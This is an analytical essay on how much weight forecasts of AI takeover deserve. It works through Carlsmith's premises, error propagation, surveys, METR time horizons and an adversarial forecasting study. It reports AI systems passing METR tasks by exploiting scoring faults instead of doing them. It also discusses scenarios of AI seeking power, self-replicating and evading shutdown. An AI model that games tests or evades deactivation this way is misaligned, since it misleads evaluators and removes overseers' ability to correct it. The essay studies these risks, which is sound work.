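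| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
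| All six | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

(The reviewers' ranges leave out one answer on the last premise that may come from a misreading, and the answers of a reviewer who merged several premises.)

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six figures:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

The first five premises are enough for an AI takeover, and their probabilities multiply to 5.4%. The sixth is that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. This is largely an ethical question, so no record of past forecasts could supply an error rate for it.

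The inputs are one person's judgements. For the first premise he drew on Open Philanthropy's research into AI timelines and on expert opinion. He based the others on arguments about incentives, engineering and politics, and asked readers to hold all the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022, about a year after he published the report, he raised the total to more than 10% but did not revise the six figures to show which had changed.

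A forecaster should respond to a year of new evidence, but nobody can tell from the published numbers whether he was doing that or responding to a change of mood. A lawyer could call the revision unreliable, since a fingerprint examiner who doubted an old match would have to say what had changed.

The reviewers' totals differ by a factor of nearly four million. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI. The median of the twelve is just under 3%, fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%, but a median is weak evidence of accuracy when the answers range from near zero to more likely than not.

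The superforecasters thought dangerous AI systems were more likely than he did, but they thought disaster was much less likely once those systems existed. A court choosing between 5% and 1% would therefore need evidence about how well people would contain misbehaving systems, and a better estimate of when the systems will arrive would hardly help.

### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the six probabilities is wrong by a factor of 1.5, so that a true 40% might appear as 60% or about 27%. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured the errors. If all six are too high, the product is too high by

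$$1.5^6 \approx 11.4$$

If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. Statisticians add independent errors by squaring them, summing the squares and taking the square root. For multiplied quantities they do this with logarithms, which gives a typical error of

$$e^{\sqrt{6}\,\ln 1.5} \approx 2.7$$

Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between the errors, $\rho$, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always go together:

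$$e^{\ln 1.5\,\sqrt{6(1+5\rho)}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of about 6.4. So the same six errors can combine into a modest mistake or a large one, depending on their correlation, which forecasters almost never report.

If the errors are independent, a total of 5.1% has a range of about 1.9% to 14%. If every figure is too high, the true total is about 0.45%. If every figure is too low, it is about 34%, with each premise capped at 100%. Carlsmith got a similar range, about 1% to 40%, when he tried low and high values for his premises.

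His errors probably do lean the same way to some extent, because one person's optimism or pessimism is likely to affect every answer. He acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI are "heavily selected" for being worried about it. Some reviewers also gave consistently high or low answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gave between 75% and 95% to each of the three premises about unsafe systems, power-seeking and loss of control. Thorstad gave 30% or less to all three. The philosopher David Wallace was an exception, giving the first premise 10% and the trillion-dollar premise 95%.

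Sceptics who review one another's work, or who share a low opinion of AI, can also make errors in the same direction. A judge could ask whether different people estimated the steps without seeing each other's answers. If they did, the figure of 2.7, which assumes independent errors, would be easier to defend.

### When the steps depend on each other

A forecaster can also go wrong by misjudging how the events themselves are related. titotal recalls that in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had split the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that the figure was far too low.

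The mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, like coin tosses. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than 50%.

The same applies to forecasts of AI takeover. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would have learned that companies release unsafe systems and that governments fail to stop them. Both facts would raise the chance that the problem then gets out of control. Carlsmith put that chance at 40%, writing that by then "things are looking dire", while the superforecasters put it at 5%. Either Carlsmith or the superforecasters misjudged what such a disaster would reveal, or they were imagining different disasters.

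People who worry about AI call this kind of underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters who do not fully imagine the earlier steps coming true assign too low a probability to the later ones. They are also reluctant to assign any step a probability as high as 98%, so each extra step lowers the combined probability. Six steps at 90% each give a combined probability of only 53%.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Part of the gap may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. A lawyer could still quote either figure as the superforecasters' view.

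Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Soares thought the argument should be broken down the other way, since survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If safety required six successes at 80% each, the chance of all six would be 26%. Each way of dividing up the future makes whichever outcome needs the most steps look unlikely. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which division is right, and an argument can also fail because its structure is flawed, which no adjustment to the individual steps would correct.

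The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is a lower limit even within his own argument. He points out that a catastrophe could happen with some of the premises false, for example if someone built dangerous systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. Several reviewers seem to have allowed for this. Kokotajlo's six probabilities, for example, multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

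### Bates's 5,000 simulations

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022), a health economist, tried to account for people's uncertainty throughout the calculation. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, and asked them six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, on the assumption that someone would invent AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

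Next, a computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates summarised the results with their geometric mean, 1.6%.

Bates is right that a single low answer drags down the whole product. If five steps each have a probability of 60% and the sixth has 10%, the total is below 1%, and raising one of the 60% steps to 100% only brings it to about 1.3%. Low results are therefore common, and reviewers with moderate views on most premises can still end up with very low totals.

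The headline figure is much harder to defend. An ordinary average adds the results and divides by their number. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which gives very small results much more influence. (Bates averaged the odds, meaning the chance of the event divided by the chance that it does not happen, and converted the answer back into a probability.)

Suppose someone believes there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 49%. They should bet as if the risk were 25%, because that is how often the disaster would happen over many such cases. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Bates's own results show the problem too. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute 2.5 percentage points, so the total cannot be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations is about 9.7%. (It is lower than 18.7% because Bates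 had also averaged the answers to each question as odds, which gives more weight to answers near 100%.)

The best defence of the geometric mean is that it has worked well for combining different forecasters' answers to one question. But each of the 5,000 results mixes answers from up to six people, and perhaps nobody holds that combination of views. To pool opinions, one could have multiplied each respondent's six answers first and then combined the 42 totals.

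Mixing answers from different respondents also loses the correlation between each person's answers. Suppose half the respondents give 90% to each of two steps and the other half give 10% to each. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% for the first group and 1% for the second, an average of 41%. If the computer mixes the answers at random, the average falls to 25%. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

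One survey of 42 people supports 18.7%, 9.7% or 1.6%, depending on the averaging method. An expert who gave a court only one of these figures would have to explain the choice, and no one should use 1.6% to decide how much to spend on preventing the disaster. The spread of the simulations can still show which questions matter most. For Bates's respondents, the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving system, which is also where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree most.

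### A trend with a measurable error

Extending a trend is one component method whose errors researchers can measure. For AI, the most widely used trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR times skilled people doing software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

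In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is so wide mainly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a system. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* corrected the estimates for recent systems, lowering them by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. The correction was small compared with the interval, but METR had not allowed for it when calculating the interval.

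Cheating causes a different kind of error. An AI system sometimes passes a test by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. A researcher can count that as a failure, count it as a success or drop the attempt. In June 2026, METR reported three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. More tests would not tell METR which figure to use, because that depends on what the time horizon is meant to measure. Someone interested in useful work would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about AI takeover might find the ability to cheat successfully more alarming.

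A forecaster also has to choose how much past data to extrapolate from. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the length of task that systems complete 80% of the time doubles about every 4.2 months. Growing from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to one of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes 7.4 doublings. That would take less than two years at 89 days per doubling and about four years at 196.

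Anyone can check an extrapolation of this kind once the forecast date has passed. In March 2025 METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and the leading system then had a horizon of about an hour. Extending that trend would have given about three hours by February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours, about four times as long. METR had noted that progress since 2024 looked faster, with a doubling time closer to four months. Extending that faster trend would have given about seven hours, still too low by a factor of about 1.7. This is only one short test, but an expert who relies on the trend could report it and add others as new systems appear.

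Such an error matters more when the deadline is close. A difference of two years could be decisive for a forecast of takeover by 2030. It hardly matters for Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 unless the trend stops, which the confidence interval can't rule out. The interval also doesn't show whether a system that completes year-long software tasks could win a struggle for power with people.

### The same researchers, 69 years apart

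Surveys of experts are another common source of dates for advanced AI. Researchers working with AI Impacts, the group behind the 2016 survey, have asked experts two questions that should have nearly the same answer. One is when human-level AI will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task ("high-level machine intelligence" in the surveys). The other is when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people ("full automation of labour").

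| Survey | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three surveys the researchers put it decades later. Slow adoption by employers does not explain the gap, because the forecasts were about what would be feasible. Respondents were assigned one of the two questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is also an unlikely explanation.

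At least one set of answers must therefore be badly wrong, and this is a rare case where we can tell before the outcomes are known. The check gives a minimum size for the error but doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The researchers may have pictured a machine when asked about tasks and a whole economy when asked about jobs, which would make the automation of tasks seem closer.

An expert who took Carlsmith's first premise from the 2023 survey could get a probability above 50% for 2070 from the question about tasks, and one below 50% from the question about occupations. A careful expert would report both. (His systems need only outperform people at some important tasks, so neither question fits his premise exactly.)

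Wording also affects answers about the danger. In the 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI systems, the median was 10%. The specific event cannot be more likely than the general one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily gave contradictory answers, but an opposing lawyer could reasonably ask how much of the 10% came from the wording rather than the evidence.

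### Nuclear reactors, where the components had records

Engineers have combined component error rates for decades, and in some fields enough time has passed to compare the totals with what happened. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. His team started from a fault such as a broken pipe, then multiplied the probabilities that each safety system would work or fail. Carlsmith's argument has the same structure, but Rasmussen's team had industry records of how often pumps, valves and switches failed.

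Those records did not show how often parts failed together. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. Both will fail once in a million attempts if the failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if one failure always causes the other. When Rasmussen's team did not know how closely failures were linked, it often took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is about 1 in 32,000. That may be a reasonable guess, but it isn't a measurement, and the true rate could be up to about 30 times higher or lower.

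In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the general method but criticised this technique, among others. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but judged their error ranges "greatly understated". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

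By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five large ones had melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 2,900 reactor-years, seven times the study's rate and slightly outside its factor-of-five margin of error. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl had a Soviet design. American reactors have had one meltdown in about 4,500 reactor-years. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one would have been about 20%, so the American record fits the study fairly well.

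At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors, and three of them melted down. Multiplying the three reactors' separate risks, as if they were independent, would have made this seem practically impossible.

The study was still useful because it had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of danger, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Breaking the problem into steps showed people where to look, even though they could not trust the overall estimate.

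### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, found that working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

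NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of exactly two losses was about 24% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were, so the two losses are roughly 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. Few one-off forecasts will be tested so clearly, and this test was possible only because the Shuttle flew again after the first disaster.

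The managers had reasoned that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success must be very close to 1. A NASA safety officer had found 121 failures among nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches, or about 1 in 25. He thought mature rockets might fail once in 50 launches, and once in 100 with special care. His estimates, based on a rough reference class, were far more accurate than the managers' confident judgement about the Shuttle itself.

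The engineers' figure was not right for every flight either. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated that the risk had been about 1 in 9 on the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. If so, no single rate applied to all the flights, because engineers kept changing the Shuttle, partly in response to accidents. AI companies change their systems much faster than NASA changed the Shuttle, so a failure rate measured on one system may not hold for the next.

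### How much of the total can anyone measure?

Even if trends in AI ability removed all doubt about Carlsmith's first premise, the most measurable of the six, the range around his total would barely narrow. With the other five premises each still off by a factor of 1.5, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 2.7 if the errors were independent, and by a factor of 7.6 instead of 11.4 if they all went in the same direction. If the trends showed that the systems were certain to arrive by 2070, his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%.

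For the steps that matter more, researchers can collect relevant facts, such as how often a system that passes its safety tests misbehaves in use, but they have no count of how often large-scale misbehaviour leads to a permanent loss of control. Rasmussen's team had failure records for most of their components and struggled mainly with the connections between them. A forecaster of AI takeover has trouble with the connections too, and also lacks records for most of the components.

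A combined error therefore describes how far the total could move if the steps are the right ones and the forecaster has judged the size and correlation of the errors correctly. It is closer to Blackmun's "potential" rate of error than to a known one. An expert could honestly tell a court that a 5% estimate might be anywhere from about 0.5% to 34% on stated assumptions, and could defend each assumption under cross-examination. But the range would not cover a route to takeover that the expert had never thought of, just as separate risk estimates for three reactors did not cover one wave hitting all of them.

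## How should the chance that the whole argument is flawed be counted?

An argument can be wrong in a way that none of its error margins covers, as when an expert overlooks a route to takeover. Risk analysts call the chance of this model error, and it can be far larger than the probability the argument produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to add it in. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument about it is sound. An expert who calculates a probability has only calculated $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

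$$P(X) = P(A) \times P(X \mid A) \;+\; P(\neg A) \times P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Here $P(\neg A)$, the flaw chance, is the chance that the argument is flawed. $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the fallback probability, is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. It is roughly the probability someone should give to catastrophe if the argument had never been made.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. The chance that its argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if so is 1 in 100. Then

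$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-5}$$

The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would make no difference. (Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both unknowns, which gives one in a million.)

### Theory, model and calculation

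Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Someone estimating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity, builds a model of the asteroid and the nearby planets, and then does the arithmetic. The argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the purpose:

$$P(A) = P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{calculation})$$

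Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He worked it out from the planet's heat before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more. They illustrate calculation errors with the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

An alarming example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected a reaction in lithium-7, part of the bomb's fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general theory. One could also call it a gap in the theory, since they were wrong about what lithium-7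 does. Either way, experts in a hard science who knew the stakes underestimated the yield by a factor of 2.5.

In a forecast of AI takeover, the calculation is the part least likely to be wrong, because anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication. The doubtful parts are the theory (for example, that very capable systems will tend to seek power) and the model (that six premises capture how a takeover would happen). Someone who was 80% confident in the theory, 70% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the arithmetic would put the chance that the argument is flawed at about 45%.

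### How often are published arguments flawed?

To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientific papers are retracted. In *How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (2007), Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found that journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if papers in every journal were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flaws go unnoticed.

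Retraction rates have since risen. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives 6 in 10,000 for biomedical papers indexed between 1999 and 2022, about ten times the earlier figure. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that journals had retracted 0.12% of all papers published in 2021, and that the rate had doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992. Some of the growth probably reflects fraud and better detection, since it seems unlikely that honest scientists became twice as careless every five or six years. Ord and colleagues relied on a finding that 62% of retractions were due to honest mistakes, but Venturini and colleagues cite later studies that attribute most biomedical retractions to misconduct. If so, the retraction rate is a poor guide to the chance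 that an honest forecaster has made a mistake.

People who look for errors find far more of them than retractions suggest. In *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, Bernstein (2025) describes how the computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 84 reviews that George Bergman, an unusually careful reviewer, had written of mathematics papers. Of these reviews, 28 reported serious errors, including 11 that reported false results. By contrast, well under 1% of papers in almost every area of mathematics have a published correction. Bernstein warns that Bergman reviewed papers in only one specialty, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

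Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used an AI system to check 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on the venue. The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes, of varying seriousness, and confirmed 83%. The system missed 40% of the errors they had planted as a test.

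These rates run from 0.006% to 36%, so a lawyer has plenty of room to choose. Deciding which papers are comparable to a forecast of AI takeover is the reference-class problem again. Ord and colleagues can reply that the choice hardly matters for very small risks. If the fallback is 1 in 100, even the lowest rate raises a one-in-a-billion estimate about 600 times. But the choice does matter for a 10% forecast, which, with a fallback of 1%, stays at about 10% under the lowest rate and falls to about 6.8% under the highest.

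One of the error rates that Ord and colleagues cite is that about 11% of statistical results sampled from two leading journals were flawed. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, found that the researchers who produced this figure had misused a statistical test elsewhere in the same paper. The 11% figure held up, but many of the errors behind it were minor. Johnson then applied the figure to the Large Hadron Collider as though one in ten articles were flawed, although the researchers had counted results rather than articles.

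### The collider safety argument

Physicists also cited the record of cosmic-ray collisions to defend the earlier collider on Long Island. One team used this record to calculate that the risk from strange matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit.

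The safety argument was flawed, but its conclusion still seems to have been right. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weak evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed anything else. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit.

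Physicists built the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider in three layers. The first was that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes should lose their electric charge only slowly, so cosmic rays would already have produced trapped, dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer covers for a failure of the one before. According to Johnson, one of the physicists said in a talk that the chance of one such star surviving, if dangerous black holes were possible, was below $10^{-40}$. That figure did not include the far larger chance of a mistake in the astrophysics.

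Layers of argument help less if they share a flaw. Bernstein describes a disk-encryption method whose designers published a proof of its security in 2007. Other researchers later found a hole in the proof and published a new proof that covered ordinary uses. In 2024 two teams broke the method in ordinary use, and one of them traced the failure to a flaw in both proofs.

Ord and colleagues then asked how low the risk would have to be for the collider to be acceptably safe. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance that the safety argument was flawed were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be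 the final word.

The calculation shows that the physicists' claim of "no risk of any significance" assumed they had made no serious mistake. The calculation is less convincing as a reason to stop the collider. A physicist could say that a planet-destroying black hole is so specific and speculative that its probability would be far below 0.15% even without a safety argument, and Ord and colleagues give no evidence against that.

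### Both sides of the AI dispute

The formula treats high estimates much more gently. Suppose an argument gives a 20% chance of AI takeover, the chance that it is flawed is a half, and the fallback is 1%. The total is

$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.105$$

or 10.5%. A flaw chance of a half can never cut a forecast by more than half, but it can multiply a tiny forecast by millions.

The table applies the same chance that the argument is flawed (1 in 5) and the same fallback probability (2%) to four views of AI takeover by 2100. The numbers are only illustrative.

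| View | Probability if the argument is sound | After allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is impossible | 0% | 0.4% |
| Ben | 0.4% | 0.72% |
| Ann | 10% | 8.4% |
| Takeover is nearly certain | 99.99% | 80.4% |

Ann's forecast was 25 times Ben's and is now about 12 times his. People who were nearly certain have to change their forecasts most. Someone who thought takeover impossible now has to take it somewhat seriously, and someone who gave humanity a 0.01% chance of avoiding it must now put that chance at about 20%.

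The formula would count the same doubt twice if Ann's 10% already allows for mistakes. Many superforecasters' estimates probably do, whereas Carlsmith's 5% is the direct product of his premises. A flaw in an argument for danger could also mean that the risk is higher than the argument suggests, because the expert has missed a route to takeover. Ann's forecast falls in the table only because the fallback is lower than 10%.

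### Where does the fallback come from?

Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what the fallback probability should be for the collider. The fallback is also a probability for a one-off event and has no error rate, so the formula shifts part of the dispute to the choice of fallback without settling it. Ann might base the fallback on the surveys of AI researchers, while Ben might use the record of earlier technologies, which would give a much lower figure.

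There is some evidence about how often flawed arguments still reach true conclusions. Of Lamport's 28 seriously flawed papers, 17 were not reported to have a false result. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects mathematicians' mistakes, finds that flawed proofs usually have true conclusions. If safety arguments are similar, the probability to fall back on when an argument fails should be fairly close to the original estimate. But mathematicians seem to have good hunches about what is true before they can prove it, and nobody has shown that people on either side of the AI dispute have similarly good hunches.

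The essay also claims that errors in estimates of existential risk usually reduce the risk, which sounds like the opposite of Ord and colleagues' conclusion, but the two start from different cases. The essay's example is an asteroid that scientists expect to kill everyone. If they have underestimated the asteroid, the death toll will be no higher, but if they have overestimated it, many people may live. Ord and colleagues start from calculations in which almost certainly nobody dies, so an error can hardly lower the risk.

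Counting the chance that the argument is flawed raises an estimate only when the fallback is much higher than the original figure, so whoever wants to raise the estimate has to defend the fallback. If a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the buyer has misunderstood the lottery, the chance of winning barely changes, because a misunderstanding gives no reason to favour that ticket over the others. Ord and colleagues answer a related objection, that the method inflates every tiny risk until it is too dangerous to drop a pencil. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out.

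Philosophers call a related worry Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this is not really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That reply is fair to people like Ann, who think the risk is around 10%. It will not persuade someone who thinks her figure is baseless and puts the risk at one in a billion. That person would be asked to raise their estimate to 1 in 100,000 because of a fallback they also reject.

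Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper could be wrong. They might, for example, raise a safety report's risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even with a 90% chance that they are mistaken and people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

### Is a flaw rate a "potential rate of error"?

A flaw rate taken from published papers is a potential rate of error only in a loose sense, because a rate of error counts wrong answers and a flawed paper can still reach the right one. Blackmun was also writing about the errors of one technique, not of science in general. A judge would not accept the rate of statistical mistakes in psychology papers as a fingerprint examiner's error rate, and has no better reason to accept it as an AI forecaster's.

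The formula fits better if "potential" is read as an estimate of how likely a method is to fail in the case at hand. Courts have met the same problem with DNA evidence. An analyst may put the chance of a coincidental match at one in a billion, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that, so one in a billion is not the chance that the match is wrong. An AI forecaster could likewise tell a judge that the argument gives 10%, the chance that it is flawed is one in three, and the fallback estimate is 2%, for a total of about 7%. The judge could not verify the one in three, but the other side's lawyers could question each number.

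The same questions would be harder for an AI company's expert who testified that the risk was negligible, say below 1 in 10,000. If the expert's argument had a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flawed argument would have to be below 1 in 1,000, and the expert would have to explain why.

Researchers could also measure a more relevant flaw rate, that of published assessments of catastrophic risk. Bernstein proposes a way to find a range that, with high assurance, contains the error rate of a specified pool of algorithm analyses. They could apply this method to risk assessments by fixing the pool in advance and paying independent reviewers to look for serious flaws. They would not have to wait for a catastrophe, just as Tegmark and Bostrom did not need one to find a flaw in the case for the collider's safety.

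## Can a forecast of AI takeover be tested before the event?

Nobody can score a takeover forecast for 2100 until the century ends, but the forecaster may also forecast events that could happen by 2030. Suppose Ann, who gives takeover a 10% chance, thinks there is a 30% chance that by 2030 an AI system will evade its developers' attempt to shut it down. If that happened, she would raise her takeover forecast to 20%. If it doesn't happen, she must lower the forecast to about 5.7% to be consistent, because the two later forecasts, weighted by 30% and 70%, have to average 10%.

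In 2030 anyone can check whether a system evaded shutdown and whether Ann revises her forecast as she promised, but not whether her 20% is right, because that number is her opinion of how much the event matters. So an early test can settle a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand on what its result would mean.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get two opposed groups to agree on such tests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 22 people for eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were researchers in AI safety or others who knew the subject, and the organisers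 expected each of them to put the chance above 10%. To recruit this group, the organisers started with people recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how much people disagree in general. The question was also narrower than takeover, covering only whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project because they had come to think a takeover that fell short of such a catastrophe was more likely.

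The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to these small changes, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed their change to the growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

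Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well either. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments roughly as that group would have. The median sceptic also spent 80 hours on the project, though the median concerned participant spent only 31.

### The best question they could find

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. The organisers developed 33 of these into questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. All but one would resolve by the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's forecast should be if it didn't happen.

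The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, or an organisation like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the middle pair of opponents in their ranking, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

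| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reaches this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR reached this conclusion, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now. They would move closer only if it didn't, because Yael would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's estimates into a single 22% chance that METR would reach the conclusion. The expected gap is then

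$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

so the best available question would close about one point of a gap of nearly 23. (Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5%, or 1.2 points.)

The expected change is small partly because someone's forecasts after each possible answer must average out to their forecast today, as Ann's did. If Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely METR was to reach the conclusion, the expected gap would not have changed. The one-point change arises almost entirely because Yael thinks the event is more likely than the combined 22%. Early evidence can therefore be expected to narrow a dispute about 2100 only to the extent that the two sides disagree about how likely earlier events are.

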